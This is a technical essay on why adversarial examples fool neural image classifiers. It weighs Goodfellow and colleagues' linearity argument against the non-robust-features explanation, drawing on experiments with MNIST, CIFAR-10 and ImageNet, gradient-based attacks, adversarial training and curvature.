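# Why adversarial examples fool neural networks: unfamiliar inputs, or heavy weight on patterns people cannot see

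## Adversarial examples and the two explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small fixed limit, so that a trained classifier mislabels it even though people see the same thing as before. The inputs are usually photographs, and the classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn to label images by adjusting many internal parameters on labelled examples. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a dog may label it an ostrich, with high confidence, after pixel changes that people wouldn't notice.

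Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial examples fool deep networks, but they still disagree about why. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes add up, and the networks give extreme answers at points the training data never covered. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks put heavy weight on faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not use.

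### Images, scores and gradients

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A grey pixel supplies one number for its brightness and a colour pixel supplies three (red, green and blue), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and n is large even for tiny pictures. Three datasets recur in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training, at 28 × 28 grey pixels, so n = 784.
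- CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes (cats, frogs, trucks and so on) at 32 × 32 pixels, so n = 3,072.
- ImageNet holds photographs in a thousand classes. Networks commonly take them in at 224 × 224 colour pixels, so n = 150,528.

The classifier gives each point one score per class and labels the point with the highest-scoring class. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which are used as the classifier's confidence in each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An adversarial attack moves an image a short distance across that boundary, to a point that the classifier labels incorrectly.

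Attackers usually use a gradient to decide how to change an image. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Training computes the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed, computes the rate at which the loss changes with each *pixel value*, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Together, these rates are the gradient with respect to the input. For a small enough change to the image, the effect on the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the rate times the change. A random change raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels. If every pixel value moves in the direction given by the sign of its rate, the effects all raise the loss and add up.

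### The perturbation limit

An attack counts only if the change it makes is small, as measured by a rule called a norm. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed under the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10 the most common choice is a max-norm limit of 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

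A fixed max-norm limit lets the attacker move an image farther, in Euclidean distance, as the image gains pixels. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 12 at ImageNet size. Neither norm measures what people see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call the max norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, and point out that it gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see changes of that size, but they can still read the digits easily. "People see the same thing" therefore means that they would give both images the same label, and only sometimes that they could not tell the images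 apart.

### How an attack searches, and how a defender measures and trains

The standard attack is iterative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the reference method, and it goes as follows. Start at the image, or at a random point within the limit around it. Compute the gradient there. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. If any value now lies more than ε from where it began, pull it back to the limit. Then compute a fresh gradient at the new point and repeat. In symbols,

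x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ],

where L is the loss, θ the parameters, y the correct label and Π the pulling back. (A single step of full size ε is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linearity argument.) Some attacks are targeted: they lower the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the right one.

Such a search may not find the most damaging point, because the loss has many separate peaks within the limit. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. This is decent evidence that a method that uses only gradients will not do much better, though an isolated higher peak could still exist.

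That uncertainty also affects robust accuracy, the main measure of a defence's success. Robust accuracy is defined as the share of test images for which *no* perturbation within the limit produces a wrong label. Nobody can check every point within the limit, so experimenters run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still labels correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper bound, since a better attack may cause the model to mislabel some of those images. A robust accuracy figure means very little without the norm, limit and attack used to measure it.

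Adversarial training is the defence that later experiments lean on most. The trainer attacks the current network, takes the perturbed images together with their original, correct labels, trains on those, and then attacks the updated network afresh. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers,

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds.

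### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image, in Euclidean distance, that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, without fixing a limit on the change in advance. They kept all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the network gave the wrong label.

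The method in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" worked on every image and network tested, including small networks for MNIST, the ImageNet network AlexNet, and a car detector built on a network that had learned from about ten million unlabeled YouTube images. The paper shows randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet classified as an ostrich after the change. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is between one and two brightness steps per pixel if the figure is on a 0-to-1 scale.

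Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial distortions do. On MNIST, adversarial distortions with a typical size of about 0.06 brought a network's accuracy down to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half were still classified correctly. Any explanation has to account for why the networks tolerate large changes in most directions but fail under small changes in a few particular ones.

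The more surprising finding was transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another. To test whether a network's weak spots were accidents of its own training, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then made adversarial versions of the test images against one network and tested them on the others. Networks trained on the opposite half mislabelled 5 to 8% of them, compared with 2 to 3% of images with random noise of the same size. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, the error rate rose to between 22 and 50%, while noise of that size still caused errors on only about 3%.

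The first pair of numbers is modest, and people sometimes describe transfer as much stronger. But the search stopped at the smallest change that fooled the original network, so the image was only just across that network's boundary, and there was no reason for another network's boundary to be in exactly the same place. The enlarged perturbations are the better test. They suggest that networks trained on no images in common are vulnerable to changes in many of the same directions.

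### The "pockets" suggestion

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained how a network can be highly accurate on test images even though a misclassified image lies close to every test image. They suggested that adversarial examples might occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, too rare for a random test image ever to land in one, yet spread so densely that one lies close to every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line will almost surely miss even though there are rationals arbitrarily close to any point.

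Tanay and Griffin turn the comparison into a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong one for every rational. It makes no errors on randomly drawn numbers, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. The example shows that high accuracy can coexist with errors near every input, but Tanay and Griffin object that the suggestion includes no mechanism by which training would produce such a rule. The suggestion also can't be literally true of a neural network. A network's scores vary continuously with the input, so an image that it labels correctly by some margin has at least a small region around it with no errors. "Dense" has to mean something weaker, such as "within a short distance of nearly every image".

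Two results from Szegedy and colleagues fit badly with the obvious explanation for adversarial examples, that deep networks are highly non-linear and can bend their decision boundaries into almost any shape. First, adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, and there is no evident reason for those networks' boundaries to bend in the same places. Second, plain linear classifiers trained on MNIST also had adversarial examples, even though they have no hidden layers to bend their boundaries. Fooling the linear classifiers took average distortions of 0.062 to 0.14, depending on how strongly training penalized large weights, compared with 0.058 to 0.065 for the small networks.

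"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculates an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a small difference between two inputs. The bounds for the eight layers multiply to roughly 790,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one only makes them possible, as the paper stresses. It also doesn't explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another.

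### Two answers

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. If a network's response to each pixel is nearly proportional to the change in that pixel, an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and across thousands of pixels the combined effect is large. Adversarial examples would then fill broad regions, reached by moving an input far enough in a harmful direction, rather than pockets. They would also transfer between networks if different networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also linked the problem to unfamiliar inputs. They argued that linear responses are "overly confident at points that do not occur in the data distribution", because a linear response keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, even though the classifier has less to go on there.

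Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether that is a cat's ears or a faint texture that happens to go with cats. Some of these patterns, called non-robust features, are so slight that a permitted perturbation can reverse them. On this account, an attack on a picture of a dog replaces the faint evidence for "dog" with faint evidence for "cat". The classifier goes wrong because it weights that evidence heavily, while people go by the rest of the picture. This account, too, explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks learn the same patterns from the same kind of data. A more specific version adds that the patterns are high-frequency, meaning that they consist of rapid changes between neighbouring pixels.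 Tanay and Griffin observed such structure in a published perturbation against an ImageNet network, but the general claim needs separate evidence.

Both explanations predict transfer, so transfer can't distinguish them, but other observations might. If near-linearity is the cause, the scores should change at a steady rate as an image moves along the attack direction, higher-dimensional inputs should be easier to attack, other things equal, and models that respond less linearly should either resist attacks or at least lose confidence when they fail. The unfamiliarity strand needs a checkable definition of "unfamiliar", and finding the same kinds of error in ordinary, unaltered data would count against it. The natural test of the pattern explanation is to train a new classifier only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class the attack aimed at, and see whether it can label untouched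 photographs. If the perturbations were accidents of one network, the new classifier should learn nothing useful. Another test is to try to remove the faint patterns from the training data and see whether ordinary training then produces a more robust network. Adversarial examples from which no classifier can learn anything would count against the pattern explanation, at least as a complete one.

The two explanations may well be compatible, and a network could easily fit both. In a linear classifier, a perturbation changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's weight times its change. The linearity argument concerns why so many small terms add up to a large change, while the pattern argument concerns why training produced those weights. The explanations do seem to differ over what a perturbation towards "frog" contains. If the classifier is merely extrapolating to inputs unlike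 its training data, the perturbation need not have anything to do with frogs, whereas if it is responding to a faint but real pattern, the perturbation contains something that frogs in photographs also have.

Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all the errors that models share, and Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the second concession by proposing a measure to separate adversarial examples that manipulate non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls "adversarial bugs". If this division holds up, different adversarial examples may have different causes, even against the same network.

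## The linearity argument, premise by premise

Goodfellow and colleagues began with linear classifiers, for which the arithmetic is exact, and then extended the result to neural networks. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a change to an image is smaller than the precision of the camera or file format, it should not change the label.
2. Such a change can still move a linear score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values.
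3. Trained neural networks respond almost linearly to their inputs.
4. Small changes to the pixels are therefore enough to make a neural network give the wrong label.

Critics have disputed what premise 2 implies about high dimensions, whether premise 3 is true, and whether the conclusion would follow even if premise 3 were true.

### Premise 1: changes too small to record

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two scenes differ by less than that at every pixel, a camera may well produce the same file for both, and a classifier should treat them the same. Goodfellow and colleagues limit this premise to problems with well-separated classes, because a tiny change might reasonably alter the label of an image that already sits between two classes.

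Few published attacks are small enough for this premise to cover. It does cover one demonstration, in which Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. They used ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values. But the usual CIFAR-10 limit is eight brightness steps, and the limit of 0.25 that they used on MNIST is about 64 steps. For MNIST, they argued instead that a classifier should cope with a shift of that size, as human readers do, because nearly every pixel is either black or white and records roughly "ink" or "no ink". This justification is about people rather than cameras, but that weakens the argument little, since adversarial examples are defined by what people see.

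### Premise 2: small changes add up

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b to get a score, w·x + b, and chooses the class by the score's sign. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels.

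Take ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01:

- At CIFAR-10 size, 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.
- At ImageNet size, 0.0314 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47.2.

Suppose the classifier turns its score into a confidence with the logistic function, and an image starts with a score of 5, or 99.3% confidence in the correct class. At CIFAR-10 size, the attack lowers the score to about 4.04, and the confidence is still 98.3%. At ImageNet size, the score falls to about −42, which is almost total confidence in the wrong class, even though no pixel changes by more than before. Changing each pixel by a single brightness step would lower the score by 5.9 at ImageNet size, which is enough to flip the label.

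By the same calculation, random noise has little effect. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction and all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the score is only ε × m × √n. That is 0.017 at CIFAR-10 size and 0.12 at ImageNet size, which makes the attack about 55 and 388 times as effective as noise, respectively. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to whatever signal aligns with its weights, even when other signals in the image are far larger.

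"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the calculation on a logistic regression model, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model mislabelled 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of those perturbed at ε = 0.25.

The ImageNet figure is flawed because it holds the starting score at 5 while the image grows. Tanay and Griffin point out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, the original score w·x, which the attacker has to overcome, also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the attack's effect and the score stays the same. Dube (2018) makes the same objection in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*.

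Whether the objection succeeds depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Suppose pixel values are centred on zero, each pixel is either +0.5 or −0.5, and every weight has size 0.01.

| | CIFAR-10 size | ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the score at ε = 8/255 | 0.96 | 47.2 |
| Original score if every weight matches the sign of its pixel | 15.4 | 753 |
| Typical original score if the signs match only by chance | 0.28 | 1.9 |

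With perfect matching, the attack removes about 6% of the score at both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet size, so extra dimensions make no difference. With chance matching, the original score grows only with √n, so the attack's effect is about 3.5 times the score at CIFAR-10 size and 24 times at ImageNet size. A trained classifier presumably falls between these cases. Extra dimensions make it more vulnerable only to the extent that its original score grows more slowly than n.

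Tanay and Griffin tested whether extra dimensions make a linear classifier easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the dimension by about 51, added slight noise, and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the test digits fail, the attacker had to change them by a Euclidean distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is typically about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The perturbations were equally visible, so the extra dimensions had not helped the attacker. But interpolated pixels mostly repeat what their neighbours already show, so the experiment tests only the effect of the number of pixels. It doesn't show whether photographs with more real detail are easier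 to attack.

Dube goes further and states as a theorem that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. The proof relies on the fact that inputs with unbounded values can lie at any distance from the decision boundary. This shows that some inputs are safe, but it doesn't show how close real images are to the boundary. The 3s and 7s that logistic regression mislabelled were not far enough from it to be safe.

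Scaling every weight and the constant b by the same factor can't change the labels under attack either, because doubling them doubles both the original score and the attack's effect. This helps explain a puzzling result in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020). Li and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with different penalties on large weights, to vary how linear the networks were. Under attack, the networks' accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, with no clear order, but their confidence curves separated cleanly. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong labels but not clearly to the loss of accuracy. But a penalty on large weights mainly makes a network's responses smaller, not less linear. One would expect roughly the same result from shrinking all of a linear classifier's weights together, which lowers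 its confidence but leaves its labels much the same.

### Premise 3: trained networks are nearly linear

Goodfellow and colleagues expected neural networks to be nearly linear because linear behaviour makes them easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid units, whose response curve is S-shaped, work best when practitioners keep them on the steep, nearly straight part of the curve.

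If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there plays the part of the weights. The most damaging perturbation is then

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

which is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient and no search. For logistic regression it finds the worst perturbation within the limit exactly. For a neural network it does so only if premise 3 holds, so its success rate is a rough test of the premise.

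| Model and data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

(The CIFAR-10 images had gone through a rescaling that gave their pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 there is not a tenth of the brightness range.)

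A radial-basis network responds strongly only near a stored template, so it is highly nonlinear. It still mislabelled more than half of the perturbed digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this appropriate, since the model's confidence drops on inputs it does not "understand". They couldn't turn it into a practical defence, because every deeper model they built with enough of this kind of response to resist attack fitted the training data badly. Li and colleagues later replaced the final linear layer of some networks with layers that had no linear weights, and also found higher accuracy and falling confidence under attack. However, both experiments used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step and may do poorly against a strongly curved model that a longer search would fool.

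Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image of a 4 along the attack direction, varying ε from negative to positive values, and recorded the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores were visibly made up of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, though it comes from only one image. It is weaker evidence that the response is straight all the way from the image to the boundary, because a single step can also succeed on a bent function if the slope does not reverse too soon.

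"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports evidence against two other explanations. The first is that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks. If so, averaging several networks should help, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still mislabeled 91.1% of adversarial examples when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted one member. The second is that networks are fooled because they learn how to label digits but not what digits look like. A generative model that learns both still mislabeled 97.5%.

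#### The transfer test

Separately trained models often give the same wrong label to an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the models all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, and that this classifier's weights are nearly the same whichever part of the data it is trained on. To test this, they made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression model and a radial-basis network.

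On the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 16.0%. Much of this gap arises because the radial-basis network makes fewer errors. Of the examples each model also got wrong, softmax regression gave the maxout network's label on 84.6% and the radial-basis network on 54.3%.

If two models spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong digits, they would agree about 11% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on a few digits, which would raise that baseline by an unknown amount. Even so, the 84.6% agreement between the deep network and the linear one suggests that they respond to much the same thing. The radial-basis figure is harder to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues took the radial-basis network's similar rate of agreement with softmax regression (53.6%) as a sign that it has a strong linear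 component. Another possible explanation is that all three models learned some of the same patterns because they trained on the same digits, whether or not their responses are linear.

#### Is the response really straight?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested premise 3 directly. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the network's scores change at a constant rate until the line enters a new piece. Their algorithm finds every such crossing exactly. If premise 3 held in its strictest form, the image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece.

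Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the original image and its adversarial version lay many linear pieces apart. The attack direction also tended to cross more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction did. On one of their two datasets, the median ratio for normally trained networks was 1.36, with half of the values between 0.99 and 1.76. They acknowledged that the argument doesn't require strict linearity, since a line can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way, and found an average difference of more than 250%. They concluded that the linearity explanation rests on a false assumption.

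This is strong evidence against the claim that the gradient hardly changes within the perturbation limit, but weaker evidence against the claim that small effects add up. An attack depends on the total change in score along one line, and the individual entries of a gradient can change a great deal while their combined effect along that line keeps the same sign. A single gradient step had also been enough to fool the network on the images in this test.

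Comparing weak and strong attacks gives a better idea of how much the bends matter. If a two-class score were exactly linear, one full-sized sign step would be the best possible attack, and more steps would not help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 4/255. One step reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, and twenty smaller steps reduced it to 0.2%. With ten classes, repeated steps can help by letting the attack settle on one wrong class, but that probably does not explain so large a gap. So the linear approximation is good enough to fool this network on most images, but it misses a large share of the adversarial examples that exist.

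#### Robust networks are more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained the network for a few more rounds on adversarial examples. A one-step attack now left its accuracy at 61.0%, and a twenty-step attack left it at 56.9%. The gap had nearly closed, as one would expect if the network had become *more* linear near the images.

They confirmed this by measuring curvature, the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the image moves. Curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They presented the result as the opposite of the "too linear" hypothesis, and supported it with a calculation. Let c be the increase in loss that would change the label, g the length of the gradient, and ν the curvature in the most curved direction. If the gradient points in that direction, the distance r to an adversarial example satisfies

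g·r + ½ν·r² = c.

For a given slope and starting point, upward curvature brings the boundary closer. With g = 1 and c = 1, the adversarial example is at distance 1 when the loss has no curvature (ν = 0), 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, the researchers trained networks with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. One network's accuracy under a twenty-step attack, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness, though the penalty may have changed other properties as well.

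Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the same tendency in another way. They defined γ as the largest gap, anywhere within the perturbation limit, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at the original image would predict. It follows that

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ.

An attack can therefore do damage through a steep slope, departures from that slope, or both. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on weak attacks of one or two steps, γ was around 10, but it fell to around 0.1 with four or more steps. For comparison, a loss of 2.3 means the network gives the correct class only 10% confidence.

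The large values came from networks that had learned to defeat the weak attack without becoming robust. Their loss surfaces were so irregular that a short gradient search missed adversarial examples that a longer search could still find. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and it makes one of Goodfellow and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They trained a maxout network on one-step adversarial examples, and its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher. Because they tested the network with the same attack they had used in training, some of the improvement from adversarial training may have come from gradient obfuscation. Qin and colleagues instead penalised γ and the slope together. Their network reached 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under their strongest attack,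 compared with 49.8% for a network of the same design that they had trained adversarially.

These findings contradict the idea that a network would be safer if it were less linear near its training images. But they concern the loss, and premise 3 is most naturally about the scores. The loss can curve even when the score is linear. For a two-class logistic model that gives one class confidence p, the greatest curvature of the loss is p(1 − p) times the squared length of the weight vector, so at a given confidence, larger weights mean a more curved loss. Some of the fall in curvature after adversarial training may therefore reflect gentler slopes in the score. Gentler slopes can't explain all of it, because a linear score would not have produced the gap between one step and twenty.

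The disagreement about "too linear" is also partly about scale. Goodfellow and colleagues complained that a linear model cannot "become constant near training points" while giving different outputs to different points. A robust classifier has to do both, staying nearly flat around each image and changing somewhere in between. Because a flat function is linear with a slope close to zero, such a classifier would look very linear to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues near the images, but it would be highly non-linear over the whole input space. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network with a hidden layer can represent such a function, though training may not find it.

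### Where unfamiliar inputs enter

None of the premises involves the data distribution. A linear score changes by ε × m × n whether the starting image is a typical digit or a patch of static. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples as unfamiliar. They compare classifiers to a Potemkin village that looks convincing on natural data but is a façade at improbable points. They also call adversarial examples out-of-distribution points when discussing transfer, and inputs unlikely to occur naturally when discussing adversarial training.

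"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports tests on random noise, but no measurement of how improbable a slightly perturbed digit is. The main test used 10,000 MNIST-sized pictures, with each pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model made an error if it gave any digit more than 50% probability. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the pictures, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made errors on 59.8%, and the radial-basis network on none. On CIFAR-10-sized noise, a convolutional network had an error rate of 93.4% and labelled about half of the pictures that fooled it as frogs.

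Linearity is a natural explanation for these results, since a linear model makes its most extreme predictions far from the data. The output layer also matters, because the error rate fell to 68% when the researchers replaced the maxout network's softmax layer with ten independent outputs.

However, the noise pictures are a poor stand-in for adversarial examples. About two-thirds of their pixel values lie outside the range from black to white, and nobody would mistake one for a digit, whereas an adversarial digit still looks like the original. Training a network to recognise noise also did not protect it against deliberate changes, even changes to the noise itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no errors on random noise and labelled clean digits as well as before, but changing a noise picture by a single gradient step could still fool it. The failure of the generative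 model supports the same conclusion, though Goodfellow and colleagues allowed that some other form of generative training might work.

Unfamiliarity is thus secondary in this account. It may explain why training never corrected the network's response to such inputs, but not why the response is large.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Tanay and Griffin constructed a case in which an exactly linear classifier with thousands of inputs has no adversarial examples. Their images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is always random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, at which point people can't tell which class the image belongs to either. Tanay and Griffin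 admit that the example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in high dimensions is sufficient by itself to produce adversarial examples. It doesn't contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' more careful statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

In a more informative variation, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the same images with pure noise, so that no classifier could label every image correctly from meaningful patterns alone. They trained two classifiers. One was allowed some errors on the training images, and its weights stayed close to the sensible pattern. The other had to separate the training images perfectly, which it did by using accidental details of the noise images, and barely perceptible perturbations could fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither property can explain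 the difference.

Their explanation is boundary tilting. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If a boundary tilts towards a direction in which the images hardly vary, few labels change, because few images lie far enough out in that direction to end up on the other side. But the tilt brings the boundary closer to all the images. In one of their calculations, the variance in the low-variance direction is a millionth of that in the main direction, and the boundary tilts from 10% to 90% of a right angle. Only 0.2% of the images change class, but the typical distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six.

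They saw the same thing on MNIST, where weaker penalties on large weights produced more tilt and smaller adversarial perturbations. They suggested that adversarial examples for deep networks may also come from overfitting and that suitable penalties might remove them. That suggestion is doubtful because networks trained on separate halves of MNIST share many adversarial examples, which is hard to explain if each had overfitted its own half. And the penalty helped only when the classifier worked on raw pixel values. After a standard preprocessing step that rescales every direction to equal variance, a linear classifier with 1.5% test error could be fooled by a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸.

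By contrast, networks with random weights are vulnerable before they have learned anything. Daniely and Shacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that, for any given input, a small Euclidean perturbation changes the sign of the output in most ReLU networks with random weights, provided each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues removed that condition for two-layer networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) and showed that one gradient step is enough. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to networks of any fixed depth whose layer widths are polynomially related, and attributed the vulnerability to near-linearity. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with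 General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions and also shows that the perturbation needed shrinks toward zero relative to the input as the dimension grows.

A random linear function shows roughly why. If an input has d values of typical size 1, its length is about √d. If the weights are drawn at random with variance 1/d, the weight vector has a length of about 1. The output is also typically about 1 in size, because the weights match the input only by chance. Moving the input a distance of 1 against the weight vector therefore changes the output by about 1, which can flip its sign. That distance is 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% at CIFAR-10 size and 0.26% at ImageNet size. Bubeck and colleagues found the same proportion for random two-layer networks.

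These theorems are the strongest support for the linearity argument, and they show that adversarial examples can exist in a network that has learned no patterns. But they can't settle the question for trained networks. A random network doesn't classify images correctly in the first place, and training on real images could align the weights with the signal and move the decision boundary away from the images.

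What survives is a conditional version of the argument. Let c be the lead of the correct class's score over its nearest rival, and let S be the sum of the absolute slopes of that lead, one for each pixel value. If the slopes hold roughly steady over the perturbation limit, an attacker can overturn the label when

ε × S > c.

The condition is exact for a two-class linear model. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, it probably understates the danger, since repeated steps found adversarial examples that a single step missed. The condition explains why imperceptible changes to many pixels can change a confident label, why random noise of the same size usually can't, and why one gradient step often finds the right direction. A high dimension makes the condition easier to meet only if S grows faster than c. Linearity does not determine the ratio of S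 to c, which is tiny for the black-and-white images and large for a random network. In a trained network, the ratio depends on which patterns helped the network fit the training data, and perhaps also on how much features overlap inside the network.

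## What "out of distribution" can mean for a perturbed image

Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples out-of-distribution points, but the inputs they tested for unfamiliarity were random noise. Testing the claim on perturbed photographs requires a definition, and researchers use the phrase in at least three senses:

- The image has a low probability density under the process that produced the training data.
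- The image lies away from the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which researchers assume natural images lie.
- A different process produced the image. People with cameras supplied the training images, whereas an attacker now chooses the inputs.

An attacked image always meets the third condition, whatever it looks like. Suppose an attacker darkens a photograph slightly and the classifier changes its label. A shorter exposure could have produced the same file, so the picture may be as probable as the original and as close to the manifold. But the classifier receives it only because someone searched for an input that it gets wrong. (Such errors do occur, and the next section deals with them.)

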